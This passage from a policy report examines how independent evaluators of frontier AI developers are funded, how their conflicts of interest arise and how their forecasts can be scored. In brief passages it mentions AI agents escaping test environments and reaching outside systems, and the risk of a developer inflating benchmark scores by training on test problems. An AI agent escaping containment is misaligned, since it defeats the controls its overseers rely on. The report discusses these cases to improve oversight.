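A policy worth $100 billion would raise the insurer's saving to $5 million and make the inspection worthwhile. But few insurers could pay such a claim without government help. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, the government covers 80% of losses above a certain amount. If the government covered 80% of this developer's losses, the insurer would save just $1 million, no more than the inspection costs. Government help makes victims more likely to receive compensation, but it gives the insurer less reason to look for danger.

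Weil acknowledges that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and proposes other tools for those risks. One is to make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as US law does for nuclear operators. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another. Another is for courts to impose large damages after a near miss. Thomas objects that lawmakers or judges would first have to define a near miss, and might not keep up with the technology.

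Weil also argues that many precautions reduce small and large losses alike. The argument is convincing for problems such as agents escaping from test environments. The Hugging Face breach caused a modest loss but exposed the kind of weak containment that could matter in a much worse case. The argument is less convincing for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the insurer may see no smaller claims before the first disaster. Nuclear operators, whom supporters often cite as a success for insurance, also answer to a federal regulator and an industry safety body. The industry created that body after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which neither regulation nor insurance had prevented.

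Compulsory insurance could pay for much of the work on ordinary harms such as hacking and data theft. The study of catastrophes has to be funded by someone who cares about losses beyond the most an insurer would have to pay, which in practice means donors, taxpayers or the industry through a levy.

### A budget and a levy

The following illustrative budget assumes that one organisation assigns three analysts to each of eight developers, and that each analyst costs $300,000 a year including benefits and taxes.

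| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 24 analysts at $300,000 | $7.2 million |
| Four rounds of testing for each developer at $250,000 a round | $8.0 million |
| A second organisation to repeat a fifth of the tests | $1.6 million |
| Managers, lawyers, security and offices | $3.2 million |
| **Total** | **$20.0 million** |

The testing figure is the least certain. Paying for the human work behind METR's 2025 paper on time horizons would take about the whole budget for one round. The staffing costs look realistic. Without testing, the budget comes to about $430,000 per analyst, close to the $460,000 a year per person in AVERI's plan. The employees listed in METR's 2024 tax filing earned between about $145,000 and $270,000, including pay from related organisations. Developers often pay much more. Doubling the cost of each analyst to $600,000 would raise the total to $27.2 million.

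A levy of 0.05% on $100 billion of yearly revenue would raise $50 million, two and a half times the original budget. A company would pay $500,000 for every $1 billion of revenue. The money could support two separate organisations at $20 million each and leave $10 million for investigating serious incidents. The two organisations could check each other's work. A levy of 0.02% would be enough for one organisation.

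The assumed revenue is modest for the industry in late 2026. Anthropic alone, with annualised revenue of $68 billion, would owe $34 million a year. If payment were voluntary, one unhappy company could withdraw most of the budget, which is a strong reason to make the levy compulsory.

Revenue is also an imperfect basis for charging developers. A developer earns no sales revenue from a model it keeps for internal use, even if that model is its most dangerous. Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its other revenue, and could do so in a way that reduced its bill. Lawmakers could add a minimum payment based on how much computing power each developer uses for AI.

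The levy would not make analysts independent if developers controlled how the money was spent. Thomas proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into a regulator with a board seat for every member company, independent directors, and a federal supervisor. Companies might know things that are useful for writing technical rules, but they should have no vote on which analyst examines them. The law would also need to guarantee that the public can read the reports. The independent research that banks had to fund after the 2003 settlement reached few readers, so analysts would need to spend some of the levy on finding an audience.

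Until lawmakers pass a levy, other sources could pay for part of the analysis. Raising $20 million from subscriptions would take nearly 1,700 subscribers at Artificial Analysis's lowest price, $12,000 a year. One donor could give that much, since Epoch AI's October 2026 grant was larger, although it may have to last several years. Starting with one analyst for each of the eight developers and no testing would cost $2.4 million a year in staff, less than a third of what METR spent in 2024.

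## Preventing and disclosing conflicts of interest

An analyst who takes no money from a developer may still own its shares, live with one of its employees or hope to work there. A *conflict of interest* is a tie of money, career, friendship or access that could bias an analyst or reasonably appear to. An analyst with such a tie can still reach the right conclusion, but readers usually can't tell whether the tie affected the conclusion, and often they never learn that the tie exists. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports on AI evaluations leave out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

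### How each tie could bend a judgment

Owning shares in a developer is the simplest conflict of interest. An evaluator who owns $500,000 of a developer's shares loses $25,000 if a critical report lowers the price by 5%. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But staff can't always sell their shares while a company is private. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, had to wait for occasional chances to sell her OpenAI shares and could not give them away in the meantime.

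A donor who owns shares in an AI developer can bias analysis of it without asking for a favorable report. Staff may soften their findings unprompted, or the donor may prefer to fund evaluators who pose little threat to the developer. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors. All three also support analysis of AI developers. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's dominant donor. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn.

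It is hard to check how much these donors still own. US listing documents generally have to name only directors, top executives and holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a $40 billion stake in a $1 trillion company could go unmentioned. Some donors have moved shares into charitable vehicles, which removes the personal profit. But if those shares will pay for future grants, the charity and the groups it funds still gain when the price rises.

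Developers' employees also donate to evaluators. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, so it is assessing a company whose rival's employees gave it more money. That could make it too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient on Anthropic.

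Free computing credits are harder to classify. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so credits for testing resemble an accountant's access to a client's books. But METR also uses its "significant free tokens" for research and engineering. Credits for that work save it money, so they are closer to a gift.

Former employees of a developer may trust old colleagues too much or resent them, although they also know which questions to ask. A possible future job is more worrying because analysts can still improve their chances of getting it by writing favorably about the developer, even if nobody there has promised them anything. Brokerage analysts who made optimistic forecasts tended to get better jobs.

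An analyst can find it painful to write that a friend's team was careless. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

Dependence on access affects even evaluators who refuse money and have no friends at the developer. If a developer stops cooperating, the evaluator loses the evidence it needs for its next report. METR says this dependence made it less willing to challenge redactions in its early-2026 pilot.

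### The FrontierMath episode

Epoch AI's work for OpenAI shows how a tie to a developer can damage trust even if it doesn't affect the results. Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write or check the problems. The announcement did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding in a new version of its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score on the benchmark.

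In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained publicly that many contributors to the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a mathematician then at Stanford, said that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to it, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see nearly all of the solutions. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. The contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

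A developer with the problems and solutions could train a model on them, or use them to decide which of several training methods worked best. Either would raise the score without an equal gain in mathematical ability. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did either. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the score but could not vouch for it before an independent test. Epoch AI ran that test in April and published a score far below the one announced by OpenAI, its funder.

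Epoch AI therefore does not seem to have favoured OpenAI in its own testing. Its mistake was to accept a contract that kept the funding secret from the people doing the work and from the first readers of the results. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by refusing any contract that forbids it to disclose who is paying.

### What the rules require

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, and Transluce wrote its policy to meet that requirement. Transluce refuses money that gives a funder editorial control, and as an organisation it owns no shares in developers. Staff, board members and supervised contractors must report potential conflicts in evaluations they carry out or oversee. Transluce does not let anyone evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it,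 including one held through a spouse, partner or dependant.

Transluce may accept payment from developers for evaluations if both sides disclose it, but it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees, but it counts donations from employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. If an employee resigned in June and donated $1 million of the company's shares in July, the donation would not be counted.

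METR is stricter about money, refusing payments from AI companies and donations made by their employees or at their direction. It promises to reduce other conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Its policy is to ask staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

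US rules for the auditors of listed companies use a similar test, based on what a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude. But they add bans that leave much less to an audit firm's judgment.

| Tie | Transluce | METR | AEF-1 | US financial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Recusal if the interest is significant | Reduce the conflict or disclose it | Disclosure | Banned for the audit team, however few |
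| Former job there | Report it; recusal is optional | Reduce the conflict or disclose it | Specific check covers only current jobs | No work on any period when the person was employed there |
| Talks about a job there | Report them; recusal is optional | Reduce the conflict or disclose it | No specific check | Report them and leave the audit |
| Money from the company or its employees | Allowed, with the yearly share published | Refused | Allowed if the company has no control over the evaluator | The company pays the audit fee |
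| Free products or credits | Allowed and disclosed | Accepted and disclosed | General duty to disclose conflicts | Gifts banned unless trivial |

Financial auditors also have cooling-off periods. If someone on the audit team leaves to become the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm can lose its independence unless a year has passed. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. Transluce's policy has no comparable period, and a five-year limit would have little effect on evaluators who have had deep access only since 2026.

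Regulators have also punished audit firms for personal relationships with clients' executives. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that one of its partners had become too friendly with a client's finance chief and another had been romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer.

Accountants follow much tighter rules than AI evaluators on shares, jobs and relationships, but the companies they audit still pay them. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates and relies more on disclosure to handle personal ties. Neither arrangement is safer overall, and an evaluator could combine the accountants' rules on personal ties with METR's refusal of payment.

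### The critics' case

Bak-Coleman argues that the whole structure is compromised, whatever the intentions of the people in it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities have links to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. The head of Guidelight, one of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, previously worked at OpenAI and at a charity linked to the movement.

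Bak-Coleman suggests that readers who see no problem imagine the same network around BP and Shell, and ask whether they would trust an environmental evaluator funded by oil investors' charities. On this view, selling some shares or changing one's mind about a former employer does not solve the problem, because oversight also needs the public's trust.

The second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1. Its check on employment asks only whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what the narrower question can miss:

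- One evaluator in METR's study of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credited in GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

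AEF-1 also forbids a developer from controlling its own evaluator, but does not expressly forbid control by a rival. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Medical guideline panels in the US let panelists with ties to a competitor discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

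Bak-Coleman finds three further gaps: AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues; donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies; and the standard can do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

Gyges makes a more personal case against METR, arguing that accountants would normally have to step aside if they or their managers had lived with or dated the people under audit. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the charity Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR grew, and several prominent METR employees used to work there. METR also received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the charity expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

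Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and some AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. The evaluators' critics also pointed to ties to effective altruism. One example was that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach was married to Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

### How the evaluators answer

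METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that an investigator was married to a board member at the time, but leaves open whether Christiano was already discussing the seat. A check on current positions would miss such discussions.

Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former developer employees are well suited to judging models. Barnes says that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at developers, because arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how the developers train their models. This is a good reason to employ such people but a weaker one for letting them lead an assessment of their last employer, since a former Anthropic researcher could explain how the company works while a colleague writes the conclusions.

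The shortage of experts is also no reason to go without outside checks on conflicts of interest. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its ties publicly. The firm would need to understand shares, contracts and family relationships, but it wouldn't need to understand neural networks.

Evaluators can also point to what they refuse and what they publish. METR turns down fees that it could easily earn. SecureBio follows AEF-1 and adds a rule that developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. The critics could make much of their case only because Transluce published its revenue shares and METR its social ties. Bak-Coleman's evidence about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. Treating such disclosures as admissions of wrongdoing would penalise evaluators for being open, since an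 evaluator that disclosed nothing would have given its critics less to quote.

METR has a partial defence against the complaint that nobody should compare it with a bank regulator. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Amodei made the comparison with banks, although Gyges blames METR for not correcting it.

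The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Elon Musk suggested that US and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would give the job to companies that profit from a rival's bad result. The White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. That would give developers more influence over their own oversight than they have over METR.

### Has anyone shown actual bias?

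Most of the critics' evidence, such as a marriage, a donation or a former job, shows that an evaluator had a reason to be lenient, but not that any finding was wrong.

METR's admission about redactions is the best evidence that conflicts of interest have a real effect, because METR describes a change in its own behaviour. The conflict there was METR's dependence on access, which no policy on shares or donations would have removed. The FrontierMath episode proves that a funder's contract delayed disclosure, but it doesn't prove that the contract changed a score.

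Unflattering findings count against the claim that evaluators simply protect developers. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said that the evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the original report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November METR again disputed part of Anthropic's case but not its conclusion that the risk was low.

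An honest evaluator would write such reports if the risk was low. An evaluator might also write them if it felt free to criticise Anthropic's reasoning but not to say that its models were dangerous. A few reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose evaluators without ties reject a developer's main conclusion 40% of the time, and evaluators with ties do so 20% of the time. Researchers would need about 80 comparable reports from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and far fewer in-depth assessments of frontier developers exist.

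Until they do, other fields offer the best guide. Analysts at underwriting banks gave worse advice about their own banks' clients, and auditors in Gujarat falsely cleared plants that paid them. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies with industry funding were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Because these results all involve commercial ties to the companies concerned, they support METR's refusal of fees but are much weaker evidence of how far a friendship or a donor's shares would bias an evaluator.

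### Applying the rules to one evaluator

Harbour is an invented non-profit with a yearly budget of $5 million. In November it assesses a model that a developer began training in January. Harbour's lead researcher worked for the developer until March and has since sold all their shares in it. One donor gives Harbour $2 million a year and owns $1 billion of the developer's shares. The developer also gives Harbour $1 million in free credits, of which Harbour uses $600,000 to test the model and $400,000 for its own programming.

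Transluce's policy would require the lead researcher to report the old job, but it would not require the removal of someone who had left and sold the shares. The truthful answer to AEF-1's employment question would be "no", although its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts should still apply. METR's test would probably lead to disclosure or a change of role, but Harbour would be applying the test to itself. A rule modelled on financial auditing would disqualify the researcher, who worked for the developer while it was training the model.

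If the developer offered the researcher a new job halfway through the assessment, the answer to AEF-1's question would still be "no". Transluce would require a report and could then decide what to do. An accountant in the same position would have to leave the audit at once.

Under Transluce's rule, Harbour would have to disclose that it used free credits, though not necessarily how many. A ban on gifts would make Harbour pay for its own programming. That would cost 8% of its budget, which is bearable for an organisation that wants to be free to criticise developers.

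The donor's conflict of interest is the hardest to catch. The donor doesn't work for the developer, so METR could accept the money and Transluce would not count it in its published percentages. METR's reasonable-person test covers staff, and the rules for accountants were not written for organisations that depend on donations. Yet if a critical report lowered the developer's share price by 1%, the donor would lose $10 million, five times the yearly gift.

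Foundations' own rules may not help either. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, required staff who investigated grants to disclose their conflicts. Depending on how serious a conflict was, it could bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Those steps address staff members' ties, but Harbour's problem is what the donor owns.

Harbour could ask anyone who supplies more than 10% of its budget to disclose roughly how much they have invested in each frontier developer, and it could publish the answers. It could also ask for several years of funding in advance and show donors its reports only when it publishes them. Donors would still have a reason to prefer favourable reports, but they could not quickly cut off funding over a critical one.

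Harbour would still depend on the developer for access. It could ask for a fixed term that covers the next major release, so the developer could not end the work as soon as it disliked a finding. But Harbour would want the term renewed when it ran out.

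## Dividing coverage and checking whether analysts are right

An analyst's tie to a developer does less harm when someone without that tie also covers the developer. Few organisations do this work, so it matters how they divide it.

### Who covers what

In the table, "regular" means an organisation reports on a schedule or after most major releases, and "occasional" means it publishes separate reports. Concordia AI, a less familiar organisation based in Beijing, tests models from 15 Chinese and Western developers for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

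| Organisation | Developers | Capabilities | Compute | Finances | Safety practices | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US and Chinese; mostly US for compute and finances | Regular | Regular | Regular | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis | US and Chinese | Regular | – | – | – | – |
| METR | Mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Regular | – | – | Occasional | Occasional |
| AISI and CAISI | Selected US and Chinese models | Occasional | – | – | Occasional | – |
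| Concordia AI | 15, US and Chinese | Regular | – | – | Tests of safeguards | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine, three of them Chinese | – | – | – | Regular | Regular |
| SaferAI | Those with published frameworks | – | – | – | Regular | – |
| The Midas Project | Mainly US | – | – | – | Regular | Occasional |
| SemiAnalysis | Mainly US | – | Regular | Occasional | – | – |
| Banks and rating agencies | Anthropic, sometimes OpenAI | – | – | Regular | – | – |

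Half of the groups in the table test released models, most of them regularly. The duplication has some value because readers can compare testers' scores, but another leaderboard would add less than a first regular report on a neglected subject, such as incidents. The Future of Life Institute reviews each company's publicly reported incidents only twice a year.

Outsiders test Chinese models quickly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out while Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, was still preparing to release it for download. Such tests need to be repeated often. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled leading US models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*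 (2026). But in October, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model, from China's Z.ai, trailed the frontier in hacking by six to seven months, within Amodei's range.

Chinese developers' compute and finances get much less attention. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only five US developers, partly because its researchers know the US industry better. Epoch AI's *AI companies* leaves out Alibaba for lack of data. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so analysts can use the accounts both companies must publish. Analysts can also use job advertisements. Researchers read those of six companies for Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* and found that the developers still relied on Nvidia chips.

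The Chinese research institute CAICT tests models for safety and issues certificates, but companies register for the tests (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026), so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away. An analyst who reads Chinese and follows three or four of these companies full-time would probably add more than another analyst covering Anthropic.

Coverage of how developers use their own models is also uneven. METR has staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has its four assessors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Nobody regularly publishes comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

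Some subjects have depended on one person. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, also built a site analysing developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* called the site "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals". According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated on 1 September 2025. A funder could reduce this dependence by paying a second person to learn the work and requiring public notes that a successor could use.

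### A publication cycle

Coverage of a developer should begin with a long report on all five subjects. The report should state what the analyst could not find out and include dated forecasts for the coming year.

Within a few days of each major release or policy change, the analyst should publish a short note saying which earlier judgments have changed. According to its *Benchmarking Hub update*, Epoch AI can often add a model's results on the day of release. Every six months, a full review should cover every judgment, including those that no news has called into question.

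The analyst also needs a public log of corrections. METR gave a good example in March 2026, when it found a mistake in its time horizon estimates. Its software had penalised steep curves when fitting success against task length, and the resulting flatter curves made the strongest models' horizons look too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

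The log should separate mistakes from changes of method. METR also found that leaving out tasks with public solutions would cut Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours. Leaving them out would be a reasonable change of method, but including them is not a mistake. When METR changed its tasks and software in January, it published the results as a numbered version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and compared them with the old ones. Each log entry should give the date, the old and new figures, the cause, and any grade or recommendation that the new figure would have changed.

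### When to downgrade early

The big credit rating agencies still rated Enron investment grade four days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. An analyst who waits for certainty, or for the next scheduled review, can make the same mistake with a developer. Publishing the triggers in advance also makes it harder for a developer to argue its way out of a downgrade. Reasonable triggers would be:

- The developer breaks a safety promise, or weakens one without adding equal protection.
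- An incident reveals that a safeguard behind the current grade did not work.
- The developer concealed or misstated something that would have changed the grade.
- Outsiders lose access to evidence that supported the grade, or cannot check an important safeguard before release.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have met the last condition. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against hacking misuse, but Britain's AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Because missing evidence doesn't prove that a safeguard is weak, the analyst could first mark the grade "under review" within a day, then withdraw it after, say, two weeks if the developer still hasn't let anyone check.

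Downgrading developers after incidents could discourage them from disclosing incidents. The penalty for concealing an incident should therefore be clearly larger than the penalty for the incident itself.

### Two analysts, and how herding wastes the second

Suppose two analysts each have a 30% chance of missing a weakened safeguard. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If the second mostly repeats the first's work, that chance stays close to 30%.

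Numerical estimates work similarly. If two analysts' errors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

With independent errors, averaging reduces the typical error by 29%. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces it by only 5%.

*Herding* means moving towards other people's published opinions and away from one's own evidence. Ivo Welch found in 2000 that when a share analyst changed a recommendation, the next two analysts tended to move the same way. The consensus influenced analysts no more strongly when it later proved right, which suggests that they were not simply following better information. A 2000 study by Hong, Kubik and Solomon may explain why analysts herd. It found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus and were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after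 bold forecasts, even allowing for accuracy.

However, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati concluded in 2006 that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus when they forecast earnings. Analysts can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because they start from the same public facts. Outsiders' overestimates of Anthropic's training compute may be an example. A second analyst using the same sources and assumptions would not have corrected them.

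However, keeping analysts apart could make their forecasts less accurate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in this finding because it sells team forecasts, but the finding is plausible, since colleagues can point out facts that one person missed. Analysts can get the benefits of both independence and teamwork by recording their own probabilities before discussing them, then publishing the figures from before and after the discussion. It would also help if they had different funders and started from different evidence, such as chip purchases and company accounts.

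### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is easy to check if it names an event, a deadline and the source that will settle it. "Safety culture will deteriorate" fails this test, but "the company will publish no system card with its next major model" passes. With a probability attached, an analyst can calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Here two invented analysts make three forecasts about the same developer.

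| Event within a year | Analyst A | Analyst B | Happened? | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a system card on the day of its next major release | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| It weakens a published safety promise | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Outside testers defeat its safeguards within a week of release | 20% | 40% | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.18** | **0.14** |

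Analyst A was closer on two of the three but scores worse overall, because the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. But three forecasts are far too few to show who is better. Suppose every event has a 20% chance of happening, and one analyst always forecasts 20% while another always forecasts 30%. It would take about 500 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the first is better. So analysts should make many small forecasts, and rivals should answer the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

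Few commentators on AI keep any such record. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is unusually open, but the predictions have no probabilities, so a safe one counts as much as a daring one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year, five given a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. If those probabilities are well calibrated, about four of the first five should come true and about one of the others. The author relied heavily on two AI models to judge the results, so someone else should check the verdicts.

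### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A reader who dismissed the leaders' forecasts because they had an interest in sounding optimistic would have made worse predictions.

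Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though fully checking the result could take years, and in November a mathematician using Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Brier penalty for that forecast is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, more than three times the penalty for saying 50%. One miss could be bad luck, since events given a 7% chance should sometimes happen.

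But Todd's mistakes had a common cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. So several misses on related questions are closer to one big error than to several independent ones. Although most forecasters were too cautious about capabilities, Todd reports that they correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

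"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the forecasters' median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a hacking benchmark.

Todd's case also shows why a forecast should name the exact measure that will settle it. Todd predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would be ones that take people six hours. METR found that choosing a different but equally reasonable curve could raise recent models' figures on this measure by up to 100%, so the choice of curve could decide whether the forecast came true.

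### Claims that may never resolve

Brier scores are nearly useless for judging forecasts of a catastrophe. Suppose one analyst puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 2.6 times as likely if the first analyst were right as if the second were. Yet the first would have the better score every year until a catastrophe happened, so scoring alone would reward analysts for playing down the danger.

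Near misses happen more often than catastrophes. Analysts could forecast how many times a developer's agents will escape a test environment and reach an outside company's systems. They must define the event beforehand and record how closely the developer was monitoring its agents, because better monitoring will find more cases. Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, so good forecasts of near misses are only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

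Later disclosures can settle claims about the past, as Anthropic's statement on training compute did. An analyst with confidential information could write down a forecast and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if the text were changed. Once the developer releases the facts, the analyst can publish the forecast and readers can check it against the hash.

A second team can also repeat an assessment using the same evidence, without seeing the first team's conclusion. If one team estimates 1% and the other 10%, at least one is badly wrong, and readers learn that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Readers learn less from agreement, because both teams may share a mistaken assumption. Joint reports, such as the one by UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, pool expertise, but readers can't tell whether the institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately.

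### Signs that people use the work

When money or permission depends on an assessment, that is much better evidence of its use than press mentions, which are easy to count but may change nothing. For example, a contract could let a customer leave if a developer's grade falls, or an insurer could charge less for a better grade. There is little public sign of either yet. Governments are closer to tying decisions to assessments. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, lists an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of AI during federal purchasing.

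An analyst should also record each law that cites the work and each change a developer makes in response. The evidence of influence is strongest when the developer names the finding it acted on, or when it changes exactly what the analyst criticised and no new law or rival's move explains the change. Answering an analyst's questions is a weaker sign. For example, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025.

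Analysts should publish these records alongside their forecasting scores, because people can rely heavily on bad analysis, as investors relied on AAA credit ratings before 2008.
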